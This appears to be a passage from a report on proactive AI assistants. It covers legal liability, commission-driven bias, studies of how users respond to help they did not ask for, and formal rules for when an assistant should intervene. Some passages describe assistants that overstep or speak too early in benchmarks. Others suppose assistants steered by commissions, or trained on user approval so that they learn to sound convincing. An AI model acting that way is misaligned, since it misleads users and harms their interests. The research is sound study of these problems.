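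The next day, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their services as a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The jury awarded $6 million. Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that the woman was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). The judge refused in June.

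Meta filed a notice of appeal in July. It is challenging the finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Jamaica Gleaner, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). YouTube is also contesting the verdict (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026). A higher court could still overturn the verdict.

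Many other cases have ended without a verdict. A Florida teenager dropped a similar claim against Meta days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled with him. In August, a federal appeals court rejected Meta's attempt to stop a large trial before it began. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the court said that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not make a company immune from being sued. Meta then agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the deal settles claims by 47 states, while Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved an agreement with 29.

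The cases support the idea that a company can be responsible for how its product chooses and presents things, as well as for any single item. The design claims against chatbot makers are similar. But the cases are only loosely comparable to those involving assistants. The young woman in Los Angeles blamed years of heavy use that began in childhood, while the user in the savings pair loses $3,000 after one message. Meta also offers Muse only to adults, whom a jury may expect to look after themselves better than children. The verdicts would be more directly relevant if a company designed its assistant's notifications to make people check their phones all day, whatever the notifications said.

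Meta would also find it hard to defend Muse with its argument about other people's content. An assistant reads other people's material but usually writes its own message, and under Section 230, anyone even partly responsible for creating information counts as its provider. If an assistant tells a user to stop taking a drug, its maker probably cannot use Section 230 as a defense, whether or not the user asked for advice. The footnote about searches matters only when the assistant passes on something it did not write, such as a video or a seller's listing. A summary of a misleading web page is harder to classify, because the error came from the page, but the assistant chose the page, shortened it and perhaps dropped a warning.

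A company might prefer to argue that its assistant's messages are protected speech, as Character Technologies did in Florida. But under the reasoning in Anderson, the more firmly the company claims the messages as its own speech, the harder it becomes to argue that somebody else provided them.

### One suggestion instead of a list

The choice of objective matters more for an assistant than for a feed. Someone who sees ten posts can ignore nine, so a feed can rank the best item fourth and still be useful. An assistant usually sends one suggestion, so if the company in the table ranks by commission, the user sees the fund and never learns that paying off the card ranked first by another measure.

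A feed also gives its maker far more evidence of what people like than an assistant does. A person may scroll past hundreds of posts in a day, and every pause adds a little data. An assistant that sends three suggestions a day learns much less from people's reactions, and those reactions may mislead. People approve a suggestion partly because it sounds sensible and comes from software that has read their mail. High approval may therefore measure trust in the assistant more than the quality of its advice, and a company that trains the assistant to win approval may teach it to sound convincing.

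Assistants also differ from feeds in tone. A feed shows a viewer a stranger's video, and the viewer can usually tell that the stranger made it and that the platform has not endorsed it. An assistant addresses the user directly, mentions their circumstances and tells them what they might do. Hinchman's account of advice implies that such a message invites trust in a way that a video in a feed does not. A standard that seems adequate for feeds may therefore be too low for assistants, both when they volunteer advice and when they reply.

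Safeguards built for feeds need changes to work for assistants. Twitter let people switch to a chronological feed, and the audit used that feed as its comparison. A proactive assistant has no obvious equivalent, because turning off personalisation would cut off its access to the user's mail and accounts and leave it with little to suggest. A sensible alternative is to let users switch off whole subjects, for example by allowing suggestions about bills but not health.

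An assistant's disclosure also has to be more specific than a platform's. A platform can usefully publish a general list of what affects its ranking, such as how recent a post is and whom the user follows. If an assistant disclosed only that it considers "your email, your goals and your finances", the user would learn almost nothing about why it recommended a particular fund that day.

Auditing is the safeguard that transfers best from recommender systems to AI assistants. Outside researchers could recruit volunteers, record what an assistant suggested to each, and ask independent advisers what they would have suggested from the same information. They could then compare the two sets of suggestions, much as Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's choices with the chronological feed. This audit would be more intrusive than the Twitter study, which collected only public posts, because the researchers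 would need access to people's mail and bank balances.

### When somebody pays for the suggestion

A seller can pay to influence any of the three steps. The most visible way is through the ranking, where a commission can add to an item's score. Suppose the company in the table scores each option by adding the user's average gain to ten times its own average commission. Paying off the card still wins with 60 points, against 50 for the new account and 48 for the fund. If the company multiplies its commission by 15 instead, the fund wins with 78.

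Commissions can bias recommendations less visibly when the software gathers candidates. No one earns a commission when a user pays off a credit card. If the company considers only products from its commercial partners, that option never enters the ranking. The company could then rank the remaining options entirely by the user's gain, suggest the new account, and truthfully say that commissions do not affect its ranking. An investigator who examined only the ranking formula would find nothing wrong, but the user would be $20 worse off on average than if the software had considered paying off the card.

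A "sponsored" label helps less on a single notification from an assistant than on a page of search results. Someone who sees the label on a search result can skip to an unpaid one, but a single notification offers no alternative. The label gives the user a reason to be suspicious, which is useful, but they still don't know what the assistant would have suggested if nobody had paid.

Meta's promise to keep Muse conversations out of its advertising systems limits what data can flow from the assistant to the advertising business. It does not cover whether money can influence what the assistant suggests, so users would need a separate promise about that.

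Breaking such promises can be expensive. In another New Mexico case, a jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times about data privacy and other matters, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. A judge then ordered the company to pay $25 billion, Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reported in October. The case concerned Facebook, not an assistant, but a state could bring a similar claim against a company that misled people about who pays for its suggestions. Such a claim would be weaker against a company that has never said anything on the subject.

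A commission can bias what an assistant says when a user asks for advice. When nobody has asked, the commission can also be the reason the assistant sends a message at all. If the company would not have sent a notification about a fund without the commission, the notification is an advertisement, even if it looks exactly like the assistant's other advice and is based on a careful reading of the user's bank statements.

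## How do people respond to help they did not ask for?

A biased or careless suggestion does harm only if the user acts on it. A bad notification about a share fund will cost relatively few people money if most ignore advice they did not request, but the company is responsible for much more harm if most follow it. Experiments have found both reactions, sometimes to the same tool. How people respond depends largely on what they are doing when the suggestion arrives and whether they already have a view.

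### Help that feels like criticism

Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had asked for help, and others that it was offered without their asking. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. When ChatGPT offered help unasked, a message popped up offering to work on some ideas if the user uploaded the data. Participants then rated how willing they would be to accept the help and how much it made them doubt their own competence. Harari and Amir call this doubt self-threat, a challenge to a person's sense of being capable and independent.

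| Helper | Did the worker ask? | Average self-threat | Average willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Yes | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Colleague | No | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT | No | 2.70 | 4.91 |

Unrequested help felt more threatening than requested help, whether it came from ChatGPT or from a colleague, Taylor. The difference was about 0.8 standard deviations for Taylor but only about a quarter of one for ChatGPT, partly because ChatGPT's help was already more threatening than Taylor's when the worker had asked for it. Harari and Amir suggest that a request between colleagues is part of an exchange of favours, which makes the help easier to accept, and that people have no such exchange with software.

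In a second experiment, with 571 workers, the helper was an AI assistant inside PowerPoint. One group asked it for help, another was offered help it could accept or decline, and a third received a finished draft unasked. Workers found both the offer and the draft more threatening than requested help, by about 0.3 standard deviations, and the two did not differ reliably from each other. The approval steps in Dots and Muse may therefore prevent unwanted actions without making the suggestions more welcome.

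Harari and Amir attribute people's reluctance to self-threat. But by a rough calculation from their figures, self-threat accounts for only about a quarter of the drop in willingness to accept ChatGPT's help in the first experiment, and about two-fifths of the drop for the PowerPoint offer in the second. Annoyance or a loss of control could explain much of the rest, and Harari and Amir do not try to rule these out. They also measured threat and willingness in the same questionnaire, so they cannot show that one caused the other. Diebel and colleagues (2024), whom they cite, similarly found that proactive AI support lowered users' sense of competence, particularly when the AI displayed a lot of knowledge.

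The participants only imagined the help and reported what they thought they would do. Accepting help with the task might also make someone look less able at their job. A message about an idle savings account may bother people less, since no colleague sees it, although few people enjoy hearing that they have managed their money badly.

*The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes* distinguishes wanting advice from asking for it, using a survey about recent conversations and a study of hypothetical ones. Advice had better results when recipients wanted it. People who had not asked for advice rated it less useful and were less likely to follow it than people who had, but the difference depended on whether they wanted advice. Someone who pays for a proactive assistant presumably wants advice, so experiments in which a pop-up surprises an office worker may overstate how much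 subscribers will resist unrequested help.

### Doing the opposite

Reactance theory, which Jack Brehm set out in 1966, offers an explanation for hostile reactions to advice. It holds that people who feel that someone is restricting their freedom try to restore it, sometimes by choosing exactly what the other person discouraged. The theory has held up fairly well. *Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) reports a web experiment on advice with 955 people, in which the process the theory predicts fitted the results better than the alternatives did.

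Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, looked for this backlash among consumers. They showed 130 students the taste ratings and calories of four possible granola bars, two of which were clearly better than the others. Each student then read a recommendation from either a health magazine or a shopper at a taste test. When the magazine recommended one of the good bars, 71% of students chose it. When the magazine strongly advised against the same bar, 93% chose it, and students given this advice were much less satisfied with the experience of deciding. The opinion of the shopper, whom students had less reason to believe, made no reliable difference.

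The groups had only about 16 students each, but three further experiments found a similar pattern. In one, with 90 students, the magazine advised half of them against the good bar. Among those advised against it, 95% of the students who thought they might receive the bar they picked chose it anyway, compared with 44% of those who expected a random one. In another, with 119 students, 79% of those who generally dislike restrictions chose the bar against advice, compared with 36% of the rest. The last experiment, with 99 students, replaced the granola bars with cars and the health magazine with a motoring one. Among students advised against the best car, 92% of those who dislike restrictions chose it, compared with just over half of the others.

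None of the four experiments included a group that had asked for the advice, so they cannot show that people rebelled because they had not asked for it. They do show that people reacted to being contradicted. A user who asks "Should I put my reserve into this fund?" while hoping for a yes might react the same way to a careful no.

This makes resistance an unreliable protection. In the savings pair, the user has no opinion about share funds when the notification arrives, and Fitzsimons and Lehmann doubt that their results extend to people who get advice before they have formed a preference. The medicine pair is more worrying because a user who is tired of feeling dizzy may already want to stop the tablets. The dangerous message fits that wish, while the careful one, to speak to a pharmacist before changing anything, conflicts with it, so if either message provokes a backlash, it is probably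 the careful one.

### Programmers and good moments

Studies of working software are more favourable to unrequested help. Researchers have often tested such help in programming, because the assistant can see the work and the researchers can check the result.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, gave 65 students in the United States 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 with one of three proactive versions. The proactive versions raised the share of automated tests that the students' programs passed by 12% to 18%. They also helped some students who did not know what to ask, one of whom said of the ordinary assistant, "I really wasn't sure what to ask for".

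The students' opinions varied much more than their results. One version of the assistant waited at least 20 seconds between rounds of suggestions and showed three at a time, and 90% of the students who used it preferred it to the ordinary assistant. Another waited only five seconds and showed five suggestions at a time. It raised test results by about 12%, but only 47% preferred it, and many called it distracting or annoying.

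However, the proactive assistants could read the students' code, unlike the ordinary one, so some of the improvement may come from being able to read the code rather than from offering help unasked. A fair test would give both versions the same access, as the matched pairs do.

In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), 18 computer science students each used three versions of a programming assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which is several generations older than the model behind Dots. One version waited for questions, and the other two offered help unasked. On a disruption scale that went up to 7, students gave the version that waited 1.6, the proactive version that gave little sign of what it was doing 4.6, and the proactive version that displayed its own cursor and status 3.8. The difference between the two proactive versions could be chance. Several students felt that the proactive versions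 made them more efficient, but the group took about the same time to finish their tasks with all three.

Timing made a large difference. The two proactive versions intervened 398 times. Students used 53% of these interventions, ignored or missed 35%, and found 12% disruptive. They used 73% of those that came just after they pasted in several lines of code, and 67% of those that came after they ran the program. Messages triggered by inactivity worked badly because students who had stopped typing were often thinking hard, not mentally free as the designers had assumed.

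Professional developers showed a similar pattern in their own work. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) added proactive suggestions about code quality to a commercial programming tool for five days. When the assistant offered a review just after a developer committed a finished set of changes, developers opened 52% of the offers. When it offered more help just after they rejected one of its edits, they opened 31% and dismissed 62%. One developer said these offers felt "like advertisement".

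Timing may not be the whole explanation, because an offer to review finished work is a different kind of help from another attempt by an assistant that has just failed. The number of machines in active use also fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth, so the steady engagement rates that Kuo and colleagues report may partly reflect who kept using the assistant.

Both studies found that people dealt with unrequested suggestions faster than with answers to their own questions. The professionals took an average of 45 seconds to respond to a code suggestion in a chat the assistant had started, and 101 seconds in a chat they had started themselves. Kuo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that well-timed help fits what people are already thinking about, but it could equally mean that people check unrequested help less carefully. The timing covered only suggestions that developers accepted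 or copied, not the ones they read and rejected.

Some evidence supports the less flattering explanation. Half of the 18 students came to rely on the AI to write the code while they reviewed it, and one noticed "paying less attention to what exactly was being written". A programmer who does this can still find the mistake by running tests, but someone who moves their savings has no such test and may learn of the mistake only when they need the money, for example to repair a broken boiler.

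### Writers who set their own interruptions

In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) let people decide in advance what help they wanted and when. For a week, 16 employees of a large software company wrote whatever they liked in an editor with AI "partners" they had designed themselves. For example, a writer could create a partner to supply evidence and set it to respond when a claim lacked support. When a partner had a suggestion, a small tag appeared beside the text and faded after 15 seconds if the writer kept typing. Clicking the tag showed the suggestion, phrased as a question.

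Even with this much control, the writers ignored 58% of the 1,100 interventions. They opened 20% and used them only for ideas. In the remaining 22%, they asked the partner to write or revise text, and they kept the result 84% of the time. They ignored 64% of the tags that appeared after a pause, but only 35% of those that appeared after they had selected text. Selecting a passage and waiting is close to asking for help with it, which supports treating "unasked" as a matter of degree.

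Writers did not necessarily dislike the tags they ignored. They gave the partners' help an average of 8.1 out of 10, and several valued being able to let a suggestion fade without dismissing it. Most also liked suggestions phrased as questions, which left them feeling in charge. But a question is little use to someone who lacks the knowledge to answer it. One writer objected that "you actually have to tell me what I missed". For the same reason, an assistant warning a user about two drugs that can kill in combination should state the danger, not just ask whether the user has considered it.

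Another writer worried that if every suggestion came with a button to make the AI write the text, people would be "prone to just maybe always click it". An assistant that attaches a purchase button to its advice about savings encourages the same habit where users have more to lose.

These writers were probably inclined to welcome the interruptions, because they all already used AI for writing at least once a week and had designed the partners that interrupted them. The study also did not include a version that waited for requests, so it cannot show whether the partners improved anyone's writing.

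### Too much help, and too little

An assistant can also volunteer advice while answering a question, such as recommending another provider after explaining an internet bill. *Precision Proactivity* (Lepine, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined conversations in which 34 finance professionals used GPT-4o for a complex valuation. Those who used more of the AI's material tended to produce better work. But their work tended to be worse where the conversation was cluttered or badly organised, and this association was about three times as strong as the one with task difficulty. The strongest predictor of decline was the model moving the conversation to a different part of the task.

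Less experienced professionals gained more from the AI's material and suffered more from the clutter. This complicates the argument that proactive help serves people who do not know what to ask, because those people may also be the least able to ignore what they do not need. But the findings are correlations. Someone who is struggling may produce a messier conversation, so their difficulty could explain both the clutter and the poor work. Lepine and colleagues also estimated mental effort from the transcripts rather than measuring it directly.

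In other settings, the problem is an assistant that stays quiet. Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues (2026), in *(Computer) Vision in Action*, filmed a blind woman looking for a stain on a blanket, first with an AI voice agent and then with a sighted volunteer, both of whom could see through her phone's camera. The volunteer responded to what came into view without being asked, but the agent did not, which made it a much poorer partner. A single case cannot show how often this happens, but it is a useful corrective to experiments in offices, because the woman could not have asked about the stain at the right moment without already knowing where it was.

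Rudaz and colleagues nevertheless hesitate to recommend that voice agents copy everything the volunteer did. They question whether software should decide what deserves attention in a shared task, as whoever speaks first does.

### Why acceptance rates mislead

Companies can easily count how many suggestions people accept, but that count doesn't measure how much the suggestions helped. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, 70 good and 30 bad, and a user accepts 60 of them. A user who can tell the difference might accept 60 good ones and no bad ones, while one who accepts without looking would end up with, on average, 42 good ones and 18 bad ones.

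In the studies of real tools, people's use of the help did not always match their opinion of it. Developers opened just over half of the reviews offered after a commit, but only 27% of those surveyed rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable. The writers ignored most of their partners' tags but were still pleased with them. Chen and colleagues point out that suggestions can help even when few people accept them, for instance by alerting a programmer to a problem that they then solve alone. But a correct warning can also fail to change a decision, as it did with the students who chose a granola bar against advice.

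"Acceptance" also covers quite different acts in these studies, such as opening a message, replying to it, copying some code or letting the AI edit a document. A person who opens a notification about a share fund has risked nothing yet. To learn whether suggestions help people, researchers have to measure what happens afterwards, as Chen and colleagues did with test results.

It would be unethical to give people bad financial advice to see who loses money, so simulated users are attractive. In *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had language models play the participants in ten earlier studies of assistants, including some on proactive help and interruptions, and reproduced the main conclusions. Simulation could be a cheap way to test a design before recruiting anyone. It is weaker evidence about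 how people behave, because simulated users have no savings or professional pride at stake. Reproducing a published result is also easier than predicting a new one, and the models may have been trained on the original studies.

### Resistance and the number of people harmed

People seem most likely to resist a suggestion when it interrupts concentrated work, casts doubt on a skill they care about, or contradicts a choice they have already made. They seem more likely to go along with one that arrives between tasks, concerns something they have no opinion about, and takes a single tap to accept. The notification in the savings pair fits the second description fairly well, because the user has never considered share funds and the company can choose a quiet moment to mention them. The success of automatic pension enrolment suggests that many people will go along with a financial choice someone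 else has set up for them.

Where people do resist, each bad suggestion does less harm than a bad answer would, but a company can send far more suggestions than it receives questions. In the earlier example, 30,000 of the million users with idle savings ask about them in a year. In the invented figures for the savings pair, a careless reply put 48 more of every 100 askers into shares than a careful reply would have, or 14,400 people. A notification persuaded only 18 of every 100 recipients, but if the company sent it to all million users, it would persuade 180,000. The notification would harm fewer people than the replies only if resistance cut its effect to below about 1.5 in every 100.

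Resisting unrequested help can also harm users. Someone who has learned to swipe away messages about restaurants and cheaper broadband may swipe away a warning about a dangerous combination of drugs. In the study by Chen and colleagues, students who received more frequent suggestions opened more of them but copied fewer, although the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, a company that sends too many trivial suggestions makes users less likely to act on the warnings it may have a duty to give.

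The company therefore has to take care whether users tend to accept unrequested suggestions or resist them. It has to make sure the suggestions are good if users accept them by default, because nobody else will check. If users resist, it has to make few suggestions so that they still read the messages that matter.

### Whom people blame

None of these experiments with AI assistants measured whom people blame when the advice goes wrong, so we can't tell from them whether people assign blame differently when the assistant offered the advice unasked. Nothing had gone wrong yet in Harari and Amir's scenarios, and a bad suggestion in the programming studies usually wasted a few minutes of someone's time.

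The savings pair would make a simple test. Participants would read about the user's $3,000 loss and divide the blame between the user and the company. Half would read that the user had asked for the advice, and half that the assistant had offered it unasked. Another version could add a commission to see whether the assistant's initiative affects blame more when the company profits.

The result is hard to predict. People might blame the company more when it raised the subject, since the user would otherwise have left the money alone, or they might blame the user more for moving an emergency reserve because of a notification. Summers found that ordinary people give weight to free choice, which suggests that they would assign the user much of the blame in both versions.

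A clear result would matter to companies in countries where juries hear such claims, because jurors will bring the same intuitions to deciding whether an assistant's maker was careless or how much of the loss was the user's own fault. It still would not settle who deserves the blame, because people can be wrong about that.

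## How should an assistant decide whether to speak up?

A company needs a way to decide which unrequested suggestions its assistant should send, whether users tend to follow them or ignore them. The standard approach is to send a message only if its likely benefit to the user outweighs its likely drawbacks. Researchers developed this approach for office software in the 1990s. When the estimate includes the chance that the advice is wrong, the approach can lead an assistant to give advice when asked but not to volunteer the same advice.

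### When to open the calendar

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read each email a person opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could save them trouble by opening the calendar and filling in an appointment, but if they didn't want a meeting, they had to close a calendar they didn't need.

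There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants help or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. Horvitz assigns a value to each, but only two differences affect the decision. Let B be how much better off a user who wants help is if the program acts than if it does nothing. Let C be how much worse off a user who doesn't want help is if it acts. If p is the probability that the user wants help, acting is worth

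pB − (1 − p)C

more than doing nothing. This is above zero when p is greater than C/(B + C), which is the threshold probability. If B is 10 and C is 5, the threshold is 5/15, so the program should act whenever the chance that the user wants help is better than one in three.

If the user is concentrating hard and the harm from an interruption rises from 5 to 15, the threshold rises to 60%. If the user is in a hurry and help would be worth 20, the threshold falls to 20%. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026), which applies the rule to programming assistants, suggests estimating how harmful an interruption would be from signs such as how long the programmer has been idle, what is on their calendar and which suggestions they recently dismissed. Reducing interruptions this way may require a company to monitor people more closely.

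### Asking first

LookOut could also ask the user whether they wanted an appointment. A question is less useful than the right action, because the user has to answer it, but it is less annoying than the wrong one. Suppose asking has a value of 7 if the user wants help and −1 if they don't. The program should then ask when p, the probability that the user wants help, is between 12.5% and about 57%. Below that range silence is better, and above it acting is better. If the user was too busy to reply, LookOut waited for a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

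In the savings pair, the assistant could ask, "Would you like me to look at what your savings are earning?" This raises the subject without pushing the user towards a share fund. A user who says yes has requested advice, though the assistant chose the subject. Asking first is much less suitable for a warning about two drugs that can kill in combination, because a user who declines to hear about "a possible issue with your medicines" doesn't know what they are declining.

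*Jarvis* (2026) tested an agent that listened to group discussions and spoke up about errors. In one part of the study, the agent had to raise a virtual hand and wait for permission before speaking. Participants' average rating for "not intrusive" rose from 3.57 when it spoke without asking to 4.70 when it raised a hand. However, the hand-raising part always came later, so participants may just have got used to the agent.

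Questions also take up attention. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measured this burden in customer-service tasks with simulated users. Each question added one point, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable, for instance because the user had already answered it. Limiting eight models to between one and three questions per task cut the total burden by 36% to 73%, while the models kept 86% to 94% of the reward they had earned with unlimited questions. The users in these tasks had requested help, and someone who hasn't will probably have even less patience with questions.

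### Adding the chance of bad advice

An unwanted calendar is a nuisance, but unwanted advice can also be wrong, and the user may follow it. Let q be the chance that the advice is wrong, a the chance that the user acts on it, and H the harm if they act on wrong advice. Speaking is then worth

p(1 − q)B − (1 − p)C − qaH

and the assistant should speak if the result is above zero. The first part is the expected benefit of correct help that the user wants, the second is the expected cost of bothering someone who doesn't want it, and the third is the expected harm from mistakes.

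Suppose, for illustration, that B is 10, C is 5, q is 5%, a is 50% and H is 200. The table applies these numbers to three users who would receive the same advice. The first has said nothing, so the assistant puts the chance that they want help at 60%. The second once told the assistant to look for better returns, which raises the chance to 90%. The third has just asked for the advice.

| User | Expected benefit | Expected cost of interrupting | Expected harm | Value of speaking |
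|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has said nothing (p = 0.6) | 5.7 | 2.0 | 5.0 | −1.3 |
| Gave a standing instruction (p = 0.9) | 8.55 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 3.05 |
| Has just asked (p = 1) | 9.5 | 0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

The assistant should answer the user who asked and say nothing to the user who didn't. The calculation gives no extra moral weight to speaking unasked, and the expected harm is 5 in every row. The standards differ because a request is good evidence that the user wants help, so the expected benefit is larger and there is no unwanted interruption to count against answering.

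With the other numbers unchanged, the assistant can answer a question as long as no more than about 9% of such advice is wrong, but it should volunteer the advice to a user who has said nothing only if less than about 4% is wrong. A company that follows the rule therefore has to check its suggestions more carefully than its answers, which is one thing "more care" could mean.

This supports treating initiative as a sign of other things, such as whether the user wants the advice. If the assistant knew that a silent user wanted it, p would be 1 and the two standards would be the same. The gap also depends on the other numbers being equal, which they may not be. People who ask may be more likely to act on the reply. If the chance that they follow it is 96% instead of 50%, the expected harm rises to 9.6, and the assistant shouldn't give this advice even to a user who asked for it.

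A company should still be careful with users who ignore most of its messages. A lower *a* reduces the expected harm in the formula but leaves the benefit at its full value, even though people who ignore advice rarely benefit from it. A more exact formula would reduce both the harm and the benefit.

The assistant can also reword the message. If saying "check with a pharmacist first" cut the harm of a mistake from 200 to 20, the value of speaking to the user who had said nothing would rise from −1.3 to 3.2. The rule should therefore compare several possible messages with silence.

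### Wanting help and needing it

Horvitz's p is the probability that the user has a particular goal, such as scheduling a meeting. This measure works less well when the user has never thought about share funds, or doesn't know that their tablets can cause dizziness. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) argues that a proactive agent has to consider what its user knows, what they are unsure about and what they have not put into words, and that an agent that ignores these differences is more likely to overreach.

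In *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the agent estimates the probability that the user needs help and the probability that they would accept it if offered. The agent speaks if the chance of acceptance is above a threshold, which falls as the need becomes more certain and as the penalty for missing it grows. Suppose a false alarm has a penalty of 5 and there is a 50% chance that the user needs help. If missing the need has a penalty of 10, as with a restaurant tip, the agent should speak only if the user is at least 50% likely to accept. If the penalty is 1,000, as with a dangerous drug combination, the threshold falls to about 1%. The agent would warn even a user who was almost certain to dismiss the message, which fits the duty to warn of grave dangers.

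Fu and colleagues tested their system on ProactiveBench, a set of computer-use events that *Proactive Agent* (2024) introduced. About 23% of the system's offers were false alarms, compared with about 50% for earlier models trained to be proactive. Other language models did most of the judging, but human experts found a similar false-alarm rate of 26%.

They also found that when the estimates of need were poorly calibrated, meaning that they did not match how often people really needed help, a fixed threshold of 50% worked better than thresholds the agent calculated from need or costs. Applying such formulas directly is therefore risky, because an assistant that is wrongly confident about what people need can follow the rule exactly and still interrupt them constantly.

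### Speaking too soon

*When Should the Agent Speak?*, by An, surveys research on when always-on assistants, such as smart glasses, should intervene. An argues that two groups of researchers have worked on the problem but rarely cited each other. From 1999 to 2017, one group rigorously modelled the burden of interruptions on users, but had no software that could do much once it interrupted. Since 2024, another group has built capable agents but accounted for that burden only partly, for example through a penalty for false alarms or a measure of mental effort. An proposes a benchmark that would measure the burden explicitly.

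Ignoring the downside of interruptions matters because an agent can score well on finding needs by talking all the time. In tests by Fu and colleagues, the older model GPT-4o-mini never missed an occasion when users needed help, but about 65% of its offers were false alarms.

Some recent tests measure both the benefit of speaking up and the harm of doing so too early. *Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of people doing physical tasks, such as making a badge, while a headset gave them instructions. The researchers asked models to recognise when each step was complete, so that the headset could give the next instruction without waiting for a request. They measured the time this would save and strictly penalised instructions that came too early, because these can confuse people and cause mistakes. No model or prompting method was clearly best, and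 the researchers thought the technology needed much more progress before user trials would be worthwhile.

Speaking too early is also a common mistake in conversation. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, had 89 people hold group chats, write factual messages that would have helped, and mark when they would have welcomed each one. Fifteen models then followed the chats turn by turn and chose when to post the messages. They posted 46% of the messages before any participant would have welcomed them, and only 1% after every participant's acceptable period had ended. When the models could read the whole chat first, 93% of their choices were acceptable to at least one participant.

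The task is hard for people too. Outsiders who followed the chats turn by turn posted 40% of the messages too early. But the models' written reasoning suggests a more specific fault, which is that they rarely consider waiting. They explicitly did so in only 0.14% of cases, while in about 93% they justified posting a message by arguing that it was relevant at that point.

An assistant deciding whether to speak now should also consider waiting, since it may learn more and can still speak later. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes this option in its definition of the value of silence. Suppose the assistant in the savings pair sees that the user's employer will announce its staffing plans on Friday. A message about the $10,000 might be worth 2 today, but 4 on average after Friday, when the assistant will know whether the user is likely to need the money. If the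 assistant compares speaking today only with never speaking, it will send the message today, although waiting would be better.

Models also offer too much. In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models access to the mail, calendars and files of 50 invented people and asked 20 experts to judge 8,000 of the models' responses. The experts accepted 73% of the responses from the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of all the responses they rejected, 61% came too early or did more than the situation justified. Gemini 3.8 Flash and the runner-up, Claude Opus 5.5, held back about 30% of the time. Qwen 3.8-27B almost never held back, and the experts accepted only 55% of its responses. Because the experts were judging on behalf of invented people, the results are better evidence of good judgement than of what real users would tolerate.

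### What the assistant does not know

An assistant may be 60% sure that a user wants help because this user has accepted such help six times out of ten, or because it knows almost nothing about them and 60% of other users want it. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, propose that a home assistant should consider the source of its uncertainty when deciding what to do. If it has often seen someone dim the lights in the evening, it can dim them itself. If it is guessing from other people's habits, it should suggest dimming them or ask. If a sensor is temporarily unreliable, the assistant should wait for another reading. If the person simply likes variety, more questions will not reveal a fixed preference, so the assistant should stop looking for one.

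The same idea applies to the savings pair.

| Why the assistant is unsure | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| It does not know what the $10,000 is for | Ask the user |
| A large payment may leave the account this week | Wait and check the balance again |
| The user has sometimes wanted to take risks and sometimes not | Describe the options without recommending one |
| It is guessing from what other savers do | Say so, or stay silent |

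An and colleagues offer a vision of future assistants, not an experiment, and telling sources of uncertainty apart may be difficult in practice. Still, their proposal corrects a weakness of Horvitz's rule, under which the assistant asks a question whenever its probability estimate falls between two thresholds. Users shouldn't have to respond to questions that cannot produce a useful answer.

### Whose costs and benefits

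Anyone who applies the rule has to choose the numbers, and the choice can decide the result. Horvitz counted value for the user and let LookOut's users set the values or thresholds themselves. Microsoft's guidelines for AI similarly recommend letting users customise what a system monitors and how it behaves. People can probably judge how much they dislike interruptions, but they are much less able to set H for a share fund they have never considered. The company therefore has to estimate the harm for them.

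An average is often the wrong estimate. Suppose bad advice about shares would do 40 points of harm to nine users in ten, but 640 to the tenth, who has no other savings. The average is 100. With the other numbers from the table, a message to people who have said nothing is worth 1.2 on average, so a company using the average would send it to everyone, even though it is worth 2.7 to each of the nine and −12.3 to the tenth. The company should find out who has no other savings before it sends anything, much as a financial adviser has to check whether a client can bear a loss.

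The rule also leaves out everyone except the user. If the user's partner also has no reserve besides the $10,000, and losing it would hurt the partner just as much, the expected harm doubles to 10. The value of answering the user who asked then falls from 4.5 to −0.5. The user's request for advice does not show that the partner has accepted any risk. An and colleagues suggest representing each affected person separately, and not acting while it is unclear who will be affected.

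Even if an assistant counts every drawback, a large enough benefit can outweigh them all. Tang and colleagues therefore treat permission as a fixed limit instead of weighing it against benefits, and also rule out any action whose chance of causing severe harm is too high. In the medicine pair, such a limit could stop the assistant from recommending that anyone stop taking a prescribed drug without medical advice, however certain it was that the person wanted to hear it. The same limit would apply if the person had asked for advice.

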